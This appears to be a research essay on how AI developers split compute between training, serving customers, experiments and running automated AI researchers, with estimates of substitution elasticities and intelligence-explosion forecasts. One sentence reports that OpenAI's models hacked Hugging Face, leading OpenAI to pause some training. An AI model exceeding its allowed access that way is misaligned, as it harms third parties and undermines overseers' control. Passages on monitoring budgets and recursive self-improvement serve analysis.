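Companies also choose how good a model to build, whereas the formula takes quality as fixed. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) analyzes a company that chooses the most profitable quality. In the paper's main version, training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so making a model 1% larger adds 2% to the cost of training and 1% to the cost of serving. The company enlarges the model until the extra revenue just covers both increases.

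Suppose serving a model costs $20 million, and making it 1% larger would earn another $1 million, raise serving costs by 1% and raise training costs by 2%. The extra serving would cost $0.2 million, leaving $0.8 million. At the optimum, this equals the 2% increase in training costs, so the company spends $40 million on training, twice as much as on serving. If the extra revenue were $0.6 million, it would spend $20 million on each. Hao and Merrill find that recent growth in training spending is consistent with profit maximisation only if the price customers will pay rises almost in proportion to quality. They assume a monopoly and leave out experiments, so their result does not show that real companies overspend.

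High margins on inference help pay for this research. The chip analyst Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel in a later interview that a developer could now earn $50 from $10 spent on inference and put the profit into training. If it spent all $40 of that profit on training, training would make up 80% of its compute spending.

### Comparing the rule with the accounts

R&D took around 60% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, or somewhat more, and at least 66% of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026. These shares don't contradict the equal-spending result, because growth alone could explain them. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, if Anthropic spent equally on training and serving each model but served it six months after training it, training would make up 67% of its spending in a given year. The six-month gap is an assumption, so the close match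 is not evidence that Anthropic does spend equally on the two.

OpenAI spent an estimated $480 million on final training runs in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving, so final runs accounted for only 21% of the combined amount. Most of the $480 million went to GPT-4.5, which customers could not use until 2025, so the final runs for the models they used in 2024 probably cost much less. With equal exponents, OpenAI could have saved money by training those models for longer.

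OpenAI may not have foreseen the demand, or it may already have made its models as small as it could without losing quality. Its experiments may also have replaced longer training by producing methods that let a smaller model give equally good answers. If so, some experiment compute belongs on the training side of the formula. Counting all of OpenAI's R&D compute as training would raise training's share for 2024 from 21% to 74%, a range that includes an even split.

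## What automated researchers would use computing power for

Automated researchers need chips to run on and chips for their experiments, so a company that uses them has to decide how to divide its research compute between the two.

The split between running the AI system and running its experiments varies a great deal from one project to the next. Suppose an AI system plans and analyses one comparison of two small models, reading and writing 10 million tokens in the process. If it uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at 2 operations per parameter, this takes 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The two models have 1 billion parameters each, and training them on 20 billion tokens each takes 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations in total. If H100s generate text at 5% of their rated 16-bit speed and train models at 40%, the AI system uses about 11 chip-hours and the experiment about 170, so the AI system accounts for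 6% of the total. With models a tenth of the size and a tenth of the data, the experiment takes less than 2 chip-hours and the AI system accounts for 87%.

Some experiments, such as tests of a new reinforcement learning method, consist mostly of inference. That inference counts as experimental compute because it is what is being tested. Only the inference used to run the AI system that designed the test counts as research labour.

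### A model of research output

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, meaning that one input replaces the other equally easily whatever the mix. For AI research it looks like this:

output = [a·E^ρ + (1 − a)·(kL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

E is the compute used for experiments, and L is the compute used to run automated researchers. The company gets k units of research labour from each unit of L, so k rises when models become cheaper to run or better at research. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of experiments relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, so a lot of one is of little use without the other. If ρ is between 0 and 1, they are substitutes, so more labour can make up for fewer experiments. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes E^a × (kL)^(1−a).

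The company has a fixed amount of compute, E + L, to divide. At the best division, moving one chip from experiments to AI labour neither raises nor lowers output. An extra chip adds a·E^(ρ−1) on the experiment side and (1 − a)·k^ρ·L^(ρ−1) on the labour side, leaving out a factor common to both. Setting these equal and rearranging gives

L/E = ((1 − a)/a)^(1/(1−ρ)) · k^(ρ/(1−ρ))

With a = 0.5, the first factor is 1, so L/E depends only on k and ρ. For example, if ρ = −1 and k = 10, L/E is 1/√10, or about 0.32, and AI labour gets 24% of the compute. The table adds two other values of ρ and shows what happens if the same AI labour needs a tenth as much compute.

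| ρ | Relation between the inputs | AI labour's share of compute, k = 10 | Share at k = 100 | Rise in output from k = 10 to k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Complements | 24% | 9% | 1.4-fold |
| 0 | In between | 50% | 50% | 3.2-fold |
| 0.5 | Substitutes | 91% | 99% | 9.2-fold |

When AI labour and experiments are complements, a fall in the compute needed for AI labour shifts chips towards experiments. If a company has 100,000 chips for research and ρ = −1, it starts with 24,000 of them running AI systems. Once each of those chips does ten times as much work, the company has more ideas and code than it can test, so it cuts the number to about 9,000 and uses the other 15,000 for experiments. The remaining 9,000 still do nearly four times as much research work as the 24,000 did. If the inputs are substitutes, the company instead moves chips from experiments to AI labour.

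The percentages depend on invented values. Research labour has no natural unit, and choosing a different unit would change both a and k. The direction of change depends only on the sign of ρ, which researchers disagree about.

The formula also leaves out human staff, who matter a great deal now. Suppose that staff and AI systems do interchangeable work, that ρ = −1 and a = 0.5, and that at k = 1 the staff do as much research as AI systems would if they ran on every research chip. The best share of the compute for AI researchers is then zero at k = 1, 12% at k = 2, about 17% at its peak near k = 6, and 8% at k = 100. A company could therefore expand its internal inference for several years as AI systems took over work from staff, then reduce inference's share of the compute once AI labour became abundant, so rising internal use today is compatible with either sign of ρ.

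Tadepalli uses a version with ρ = 0, proposed by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Compute here means the compute used to test researchers' ideas. If all the labour came from AI systems on the same stock of chips, running them would take 55% of the compute at any value of k. Tadepalli's own argument is about the size of that stock. If labour doubles, an extra chip for experiments becomes about 46% more valuable, and its value returns to the old level only when experiment compute has also doubled. So a developer whose researchers become more productive has good reason to increase R&D compute in the same proportion.

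Counting this response reduces the share of faster research credited to AI systems. Tadepalli starts with an estimate that 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from AI, taken from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Allowing for the extra compute reduces AI's share to less than half.

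### AI 2027's projected division

Romeo Dean's compute supplement to AI 2027, written in April 2025, is the most detailed public forecast of how a developer would divide its chips between these uses. It follows an imaginary leading company, modelled on OpenAI, to the end of 2027. Dean calls the division a best guess, not an informed forecast. The table gives shares of the company's total compute and splits the forecast's single figure for training runs into pre-training and post-training.

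| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | First quarter 2027 | Last quarter 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 24% | 20% | 16% | 3% | 1% |
| Post-training | 16% | 20% | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

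Pre-training's share of compute falls almost to zero because the company trains one very large model in 2026 and spends 2027 improving it through post-training. The share for serving customers also falls because the company delays releasing its best models, which are more valuable to it as researchers. Even so, the average number of chips serving customers grows from about 80,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to about 2 million in late 2027, because the whole fleet grows sixtyfold.

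Experiments gain the most chips, going from 10,000 to more than 5 million. Dean expects experiment compute to limit progress more and more as AI systems take over research labour. He holds the share for running those systems at 6% (his summary gives a range of 5 to 10%) because a larger share would supply plenty of labour but leave too few chips to test its ideas. This is the reasoning behind a negative ρ, although he did not derive his numbers from a formula. The share of combined labour and experiment compute that goes to running AI researchers rises from 20% in 2024 to 40% in 2026, then falls to 15% in late 2027, a pattern also seen in the example with human staff.

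In Dean's forecast, the developer has so much computing power that a small share of it could run hundreds of thousands of automated researchers. In early 2027 it would run 300,000 copies of a model with 10 trillion parameters, each producing 230 tokens a second, which Dean estimates is about 20 times the speed of human thought. By the end of the year it would run 600,000 copies of a smaller and much more capable model, each producing 430 tokens a second.

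The company can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. On hypothetical inference chips with the processing speed of 100,000 H100s, it could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The fast copies finish a chain of dependent steps sooner, but all 1,000 produce about a fifteenth as much text as the 440,000 slow ones. A company that chooses speed therefore gets fewer tokens per chip, so k depends partly on how much the company values speed.

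The monitoring row covers a use of compute that the two-input formula omits. Dean assumes that the company checks half of everything its AI systems read and write, for customers and in research, using a model that needs about a tenth as much compute to run. That adds 5% to the compute needed to run those systems.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since built another model of how research speeds up. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and he understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about eight times. A July note from METR (2026) puts the figure for doubling overall R&D at about 3.5 times. The note explains that researchers have to speed up more than research as a whole does, because research also depends on compute.

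These figures allow a rough comparison with AI 2027. If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' speed, the later model's eightfold requirement implies an exponent of one-third. Researchers working 20 times as fast would then speed up progress 2.7 times, compared with AI 2027's fourfold multiplier for early 2027. Greenblatt's figure implies 3.6 times. The comparison ignores the large number of AI researchers in AI 2027, which would add to progress, and it extrapolates far from a single point in each model. Still, it suggests that labour alone speeds up research less in the later model than in AI 2027, which makes compute for experiments more valuable.

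### How the forecast for 2025 and 2026 has fared

Dean was close on the number of chips. His largest error appears to be in how the leading company used them at the start.

| Quantity | AI 2027 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025, H100-equivalents | 18 million | 16 million operating, 20 million sold |
| Leading company's average fleet, 2025 | 1 million | About 0.9 million (OpenAI) |
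| Its compute spending, 2025 | $12.5 billion or $16 billion | $16.3 billion to $17.2 billion (OpenAI) |
| Its compute spending, 2026 | $30 billion or $40 billion | About $50 billion committed (OpenAI) |
| Share serving customers, 2025 | 30% | Up to about 40% (OpenAI) |
| Share serving customers, 2026 | 28% | At most 34% (Anthropic, first half) |
| Share for training runs, 2024 | 40% | About 7%, final runs only (OpenAI) |

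The world stock figures come from Epoch AI, which assumes that chips start operating one quarter after they are sold. The figure for OpenAI's average fleet is based on Epoch AI's estimates for the start and end of 2025 and assumes a steady growth rate between them. Dean gives two spending figures for each year, in separate parts of the forecast, and the higher ones have proved more accurate.

Dean expected the leading company to use an average of 4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. OpenAI's $50 billion would rent that many all year at about $1.43 an hour each, within the range for three-year contracts in August 2025. Prices have risen since, so OpenAI may get somewhat fewer. Revenue has run ahead of Dean's forecast of $45 billion for the leading company in 2026. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion by the end of September, more than half of it in the third quarter.

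The figures differ most on training runs. By Epoch AI's estimate, the final runs of released models took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, while Dean put training runs at 40%. He may count trial runs and unreleased models as training, which would explain part of the gap. But he lists two large jobs for that year, four months of pre-training and two and a half months of reinforcement learning, each on 100,000 H100s. Together they would have used about 22% of the chip-hours of a fleet that averaged 250,000 chips, which is also well short of 40%.

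If training runs took a smaller share of compute, experiments probably took a larger one. According to Epoch AI's figures, about 67% of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending went to R&D other than final training runs. Subtracting Dean's shares for synthetic data and for running AI researchers leaves 46% for experiments, more than he expected even at the end of 2027. The ninefold increase he expected in the experiment share would have been a large gain on top of the growth of the fleet, but a company that already uses almost half of its compute for experiments could at most roughly double that share.

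It is too early to judge the shift away from pre-training, because Dean places most of it in 2027. OpenAI's chief scientist still regards pre-training as central. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, he describes a model's ability to predict text as the company's main measure of progress and reports that prediction error has kept falling since GPT-4. The essay does not show how much compute that improvement took, and better methods can lower the error without more compute.

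Some evidence also suggests that developers would use their best models internally before selling them. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR attributes much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to models that the company has not released, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. A few months' delay could be ordinary preparation for release, so this is weak evidence that developers are holding models back for research.

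### How much compute AI researchers use today

Anthropic publishes the most about its internal use of AI. Its R&D Automation Index, a prototype from September 2026, grades research tasks on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a short instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26% of the work had reached AL4 by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to Mint, Anthropic compiled the index from internal work records, including Slack messages.

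The index measures work, so AI-led research does not necessarily take 26% of R&D compute. A task that an AI system leads may need many chips or hardly any.

OpenAI also claims to have automated part of its research. In its September 2026 post "Research acceleration", it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI reported in the same update that it had paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

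There is no public figure for the share of compute that any frontier developer uses for internal inference. Anthropic has the data, and METR's reviewers received a record of its "AI agent inference spend over time", according to the list of their sources relayed in thezvi's newsletter *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had the right to redact the published version, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He considered the causes of the speed-up in Anthropic's AI development commercially sensitive and feared that publishing them would help other developers go faster.

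The 30,000 or so agents at work on Anthropic's main internal platform give a rough idea of the scale. AI 2027 calculates that one copy of a very large model needs 0.23 H100-equivalents to run at 45 tokens a second and 1.3 to run at 230. At those rates, 30,000 agents would need about 7,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% to 3.4% of the fleet that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The fleet has grown since, so the percentages would now be lower.

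Agents also spend time waiting for programs and experiments to finish. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If the 30,000 agents made no other decisions that month, each made one about every 80 seconds. At 1,000 tokens per decision, an agent would produce about 12 tokens a second, well below the slower of the two speeds. The figure of 1,000 tokens is a guess, and the calculation leaves out the text that agents read.

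By this estimate, agents on the main platform used at most a few percent of Anthropic's compute, in line with AI 2027's figure of 4% for 2026. The estimate could still be far too low for internal inference as a whole, because it excludes Anthropic's other platforms and its number of chips per agent is based on hypothetical hardware.

The company's safety figures set a loose upper limit on a broader quantity, the compute used for AI-driven research, which may include experiments as well as inference. In July, safety work used about 6% of all AI R&D compute and about 12% of the AI-driven part. The AI-driven part was therefore at most about half of the total, allowing for rounding, because with a larger share its safety work alone would have exceeded 6% of the total. It was probably much less than half, since it could be that large only if the rest of the company's research used no compute for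 safety. If the rest devoted 5% of its compute to safety, AI-driven research used about a seventh of R&D compute.

Better measurements would have to separate the compute that runs automated researchers from the compute that runs their experiments. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies track several indicators, including the capital share of their R&D spending. That share should rise as machines replace staff. But a company pays for compute whether it runs an agent or tests the agent's idea, so the capital share alone would not show whether spending had shifted towards AI labour or towards experiments.

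Developers could publish the missing number without revealing their methods, for example as internal agents' share of all chip-hours, but they have no general duty to do so. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

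## Whether AI labour can replace experiments

Whether cheaper AI labour leaves more or less compute for experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which economists write as σ. If experiments and labour have equal weight, the formula for the best division simplifies to

L/E = k^(σ−1)

where L is compute for running AI researchers, E is compute for experiments and k is research labour per unit of L.

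Most research on σ comes from a debate about a possible "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without additional chips. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of experiment compute limits how much research a company can do, however many AI researchers it runs.

### An estimate from wages and chip prices

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from what AI companies did as computing became cheaper relative to staff. They assume that each company buys the cheapest combination of the two that produces the research it wants. In that case

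ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose the price of compute halves and wages stay the same. If σ = 2, the company buys four times as much compute per employee, so it spends twice as much on compute for every dollar of wages. If σ = 0.5, it buys only 41% more and its spending on compute falls relative to wages. Compute and labour are therefore substitutes if compute's share of the budget rises as it gets cheaper.

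The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The 27 observations are each for one company in one year, although the listed years add up to 25. Headcounts come from the data company PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Wages come from the financial statements of DeepMind and the early OpenAI where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu based the price of compute on rental rates for the chips each company probably had.

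No company has published its research compute for this period. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year.

The first version of the calculation gives σ = 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would mean labour could easily replace compute. The second gives σ = −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, so more of one achieves nothing without more of the other.

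### Why counting experiments reverses the answer

The second version replaces research compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, because a test on a small model may reveal little about one that is thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu measure this number as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests.

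A hypothetical company whose staff and wages stay constant illustrates the difference. Over several years, the price of an operation falls to a tenth, while the company's training runs and its research compute both grow a thousandfold. At the end of that period, an experiment that uses 1% as much compute as a training run takes a thousand times as many operations as at the start and costs a hundred times as much.

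| Input combined with labour | Change in its price | Change in amount per employee | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | A tenth of the old price | 1,000 times as much | 3 |
| Near-frontier experiments | 100 times the old price | None | 0 |

Both rows describe the same purchases. In the first, the company buys far more of something that has become cheaper. In the second, it buys the same number of experiments even though each has become much more expensive, as it would if experiments were essential.

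Whitfill and Wu assumed a constant ratio of research compute to training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments is constant in their data. They warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. A trend in the ratio would change σ. If the hypothetical company had cut its near-frontier experiments to a tenth, σ would be 2 in the first row and 0.5 in the second. Experiments may well take far more compute than final training runs, as Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI suggest, but this wouldn't change σ if it had been true at every company in every year.

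Whitfill and Wu give one argument for the second version. If the first were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ, but σ changed completely. However, they calculated research compute from training compute, so the same figure appears on both sides of the equation, which makes the effect of training compute hard to interpret.

The first estimate is also less stable than the second. It drops to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards are used, with a standard error of 0.67, so values below 1 are also compatible with the data. Calculating compute prices differently gives 0.89, which would make compute and labour weak complements. The second estimate stays between −0.77 and 0.13 in all the checks, but this is less reassuring because the estimate depends so much on the assumed ratio.

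### Whether compute limits progress early or late

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Epoch AI expects limits on experiment compute to end a software-driven acceleration before software has become ten times as efficient. Lacking a good estimate for AI, it cites an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If labour and experiments have equal weights and experiments are held fixed, even unlimited labour can't raise output above 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level, or about 5 times if σ is 0.7.

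Epoch AI also points out that, of the software fields it has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This is weak evidence, since a field that attracts a lot of money gets both more chips and more talented researchers. Researchers have also automated much of their programming over the years without a dramatic acceleration in science. Epoch AI considers all this evidence poor and does not rule out a σ of 1 or more.

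Tom Davidson replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He finds a fivefold or sixfold limit implausible because unlimited researchers, all better than the best humans, could choose better experiments, run smaller ones, stop unpromising runs early and improve every part of the software. Some of these methods, such as testing an idea on a smaller model, have no clear equivalent in manufacturing.

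For example, suppose a team plans 100 tests of 1,000 chip-hours each. After a careful review, it cancels 20 that contain a bug or repeat earlier work. It stops another 50 after a fifth of the run because the results look hopeless. The tests now take 40,000 chip-hours instead of 100,000. If models that need a tenth of the compute would answer the same questions, the total falls to 4,000. Abundant AI labour could make all these savings, which human researchers are often too busy to make.

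Davidson also gives the sceptics' answer that a team can remove wasted runs only once. In their view, good ideas then become harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments, and progress slows again unless the company gets more chips.

Experiments may also need less compute as software improves. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments at that level of ability. A sceptic could reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that a better algorithm doesn't let the company run more of those. Davidson's best evidence against this is that he sees no slowdown in algorithmic progress over the past ten years, even though the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments. The number has fallen because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute.

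However, the relevant supply is each company's own compute, and a leading company could have kept up its number of large experiments by acquiring a bigger share of the world's chips. Based on the chip-hour estimate for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's other R&D compute in 2024 was enough for about 650 experiments, each 1% as large as that model's final training run. A comparable figure for earlier years would test Davidson's argument better than the world total does.

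The best evidence for an early limit is that small experiments seem to miss important improvements. Josephson's 2025 guest post for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a related estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better pre-training algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at frontier scale. Over three years, that compounds to about 3-fold at small scale and 16-fold at the frontier, so researchers who tested ideas only on small models would have measured less than a quarter of the total gain.

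Davidson argues that developers need only one way to improve AI without large experiments, such as better software around existing models. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which one such way would not be enough. Suppose two processes each use half of a system's compute, and AI researchers make one of them 100 times more efficient. The system becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other process still needs as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take little compute to check, as in making inference faster, and less with new model architectures. Progress could speed up for a while and then slow down.

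After weighing these arguments, Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would put σ between about 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software improvements will be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year, without more hardware.

Compute can hold back an acceleration even if σ is 1 and output has no upper limit. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an Epoch AI article, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. In a competitive market, total research input then rises by about two-thirds of a percent for each 1% increase in experiment compute, and by a third of a percent for each 1% increase in labour. Doubling labour alone therefore raises total research input by only 26%. In their model, progress speeds itself up if doubling research input more than doubles software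 efficiency. Their central estimates from counts of published papers exceed this threshold if AI labour is the only input that matters. Accounting for compute cuts all their estimates to a third of their original size, which puts them below the threshold.

### The division each estimate implies

The table applies the formula to each estimate at two values of k. Experiments and labour have equal weight in every row except the last, where experiments have a weight of two-thirds.

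| Estimate | σ | AI labour's share of compute, k = 10 | Share at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, research compute | 2.58 | 97% | Over 99% |
| The same, data from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | 75% | 90% |
| The same, other compute prices | 0.89 | 44% | 38% |
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | 0 | 9% | 1% |
| Epoch AI, from manufacturing | 0.7 | 33% | 20% |
| Forethought, likely range | 0.83–1 | 41–50% | 32–50% |
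| Ho and Whitfill | 1 | 33% | 33% |

Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates imply almost opposite ways of dividing a lab's research chips. A company with 100,000 research chips and k = 10 would use fewer than 3,000 of them for experiments under the first estimate and about 91,000 under the second.

Davidson's and Epoch's estimates differ much less on how compute is divided than on how far research could speed up. At k = 10, Davidson's range gives experiments 50 to 59% of the compute, compared with 67% for the manufacturing estimate. All the values in his range are at or below 1, so even if compute limits progress as late as he expects, cheaper AI labour would not reduce the share for experiments. The exact percentages depend on the equal weights, which nobody has measured.

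### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and eight co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They ask how much a more capable model adds to a company's research effort, and do not offer a new estimate of σ. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%. They estimate that the recent increase is about 9% per point. To get this estimate, they took Anthropic staff's reports that Claude made them four times as productive and spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

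The 9% figure also depends on counting a gain in staff productivity as an equal gain in research effort, though research needs experiments too. If labour has a weight of one-third, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, quadrupling it raises research effort by only 59%. That is about 3% per index point, a fifth of the threshold.

The paper also gives a formula that connects this effect to the division of spending:

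effect of one index point = γ × S

S is the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers, and γ measures how much a more capable model adds compared with running more copies. The formula assumes that companies divide their spending in the cheapest way. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, based on Villalobos and Atkinson's work on training and inference. They do not calculate S, but their figures imply the following values.

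| Effect of one index point | Implied share of R&D spending for running AI researchers |
|---|---|
| 15%, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration | 50–100% |
| 9%, their estimate | 30–60% |
| 3%, after allowing for experiments | 10–19% |

Even the last row looks high compared with the rough estimate that agents on Anthropic's main platform used at most a few percent of its compute. Companies may use less AI labour than would be best for them, perhaps because its value has risen faster than they could reorganise their research. The estimate of γ may also be too low, since it comes from work that predates reasoning models. Telling which explanation is right would require figures for developers' spending on internal inference.

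When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said that the share of its research compute "devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold" over six months, as Cunningham and colleagues report. OpenAI has not disclosed the share itself, but it must have started at 1% or less, because it cannot exceed 100%. While AI systems are still taking over work from staff, such an increase is compatible with an elasticity of substitution (σ) above or below 1.

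*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour. It does not settle whether AI labour can replace experiments, because it leaves limits on experiment compute to future research, along with how compute is divided among all its uses.

### When labour multiplies many times over

An estimate of σ based on small changes in labour may be a poor guide to what would happen if AI systems did a thousand times as much research work as people do now. The table shows how much research output would rise under the formula if labour grew while experiments stayed fixed, with both inputs starting at equal weight.

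| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00-fold | 1.0-fold | 1-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.38-fold | 2.4-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 0.83 | 1.40-fold | 2.8-fold | 10-fold |
| 1 | 1.41-fold | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
| 2.58 | 1.47-fold | 4.6-fold | 330-fold |

Doubling labour could show whether σ is close to zero, but it could hardly distinguish 0.7 from 1. When labour grows a thousandfold, output differs by a factor of seven between those two values. Davidson writes that the two ends of his own range differ little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but by the formula, the upper end already gives three times as much output as the lower end at a thousandfold.

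Davidson also warns that economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, and that nobody has tested the formula over the range an intelligence explosion would cover. Whitfill and Wu's data span a much wider range, but they come from 2014 to 2024, when companies gave each employee more and more compute. Automation would instead reduce the compute available for experiments per unit of labour, and researchers might respond quite differently to that scarcity.

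Past data also come from human researchers, but AI researchers could be faster and more capable as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight human AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one, and their median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a gain of that size would come from better ideas and choices, which estimates based on headcount leave out.

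Companies could also reorganise their research. Davidson draws on a suggestion by the economist Charles Jones that σ is low in the short run, because production methods are designed for the existing mix of labour and capital, but rises once people invent new methods. Fast AI researchers might make that adjustment in weeks. However, Ho and Whitfill note that some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. A project that needs ten week-long runs in sequence takes ten weeks, however many researchers it has. More chips may not help much either if the runs are hard to speed up.

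The most direct test would vary labour and compute inside a developer. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of each, possibly with AI labour in place of human labour to reduce the cost. They also suggest a cheaper option, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers would have to tell a 38% gain from a 41% gain to distinguish an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 from one of 1. A developer could give some teams ten times as many AI agents as others and the same number of chips for experiments, which would make the difference easier to detect.

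Ho and Whitfill also want studies of how well algorithms found in small runs work in large ones. A full test would require enough compute for a frontier training run, so few organisations other than the developers could do it.

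## Whether customer demand would crowd out experiments

Automated researchers would run their experiments on the same chips that serve customers, and Anthropic already has more customer demand than it can meet. Customer demand crowds out experiments if it leaves less compute for them than there would otherwise have been. This can happen even while experiment compute grows, if it would have grown faster without customer demand.

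### What a chip earns from customers

Anthropic earned $0.40 for every dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The company's published totals give the figures for the other quarters.

| Quarter | Revenue, $bn | Compute spending, $bn | Revenue per compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | $0.40 |
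| Second, 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | $0.57 |
| Third, 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | $0.68 |
| Fourth, 2025 | about 2.1 | 2.95 | about $0.70 |
| First, 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | $1.40 |
| Second, 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | $2.08 |
| Third, 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | $1.72 |

Anthropic had ordered most of its capacity long before demand surged in early 2026, and the amount "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", so revenue per dollar of compute rose. The drop in that ratio in the third quarter may reflect higher prices for compute more than weaker use of it. Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of capacity at short notice that quarter. If that capacity cost 50% more than long-term capacity, the ratio at long-term prices would have been $2.07, almost unchanged. If it cost twice as much, the ratio would have risen to $2.30. Both calculations ignore any capacity rented at short notice in the second quarter.

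These ratios divide revenue by spending on all compute, including research. Dividing revenue by the cost of serving customers alone better shows what Anthropic gives up by keeping a chip in research. Revenue per dollar of that cost rose from $1.14 in the first half of 2025 to $6.84 in the first half of 2026, or $5.51 after sales, marketing and partner fees. If Anthropic had moved a tenth of its R&D compute, worth about $0.6 billion, to serving customers in the first half of 2026, it would have earned about $3.3 billion more at the $5.51 average. That would have turned its operating loss of $0.7 billion into a profit of $2.6 billion.

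The extra chips would probably have earned less than the average. They would have increased serving capacity by a quarter, but some of the unmet demand came from people who would not have paid more. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. A subscriber who reaches a limit has already paid a flat monthly fee, so answering more questions adds no revenue unless they upgrade or decide not to cancel. Serving more tokens to companies that pay per token would add revenue immediately.

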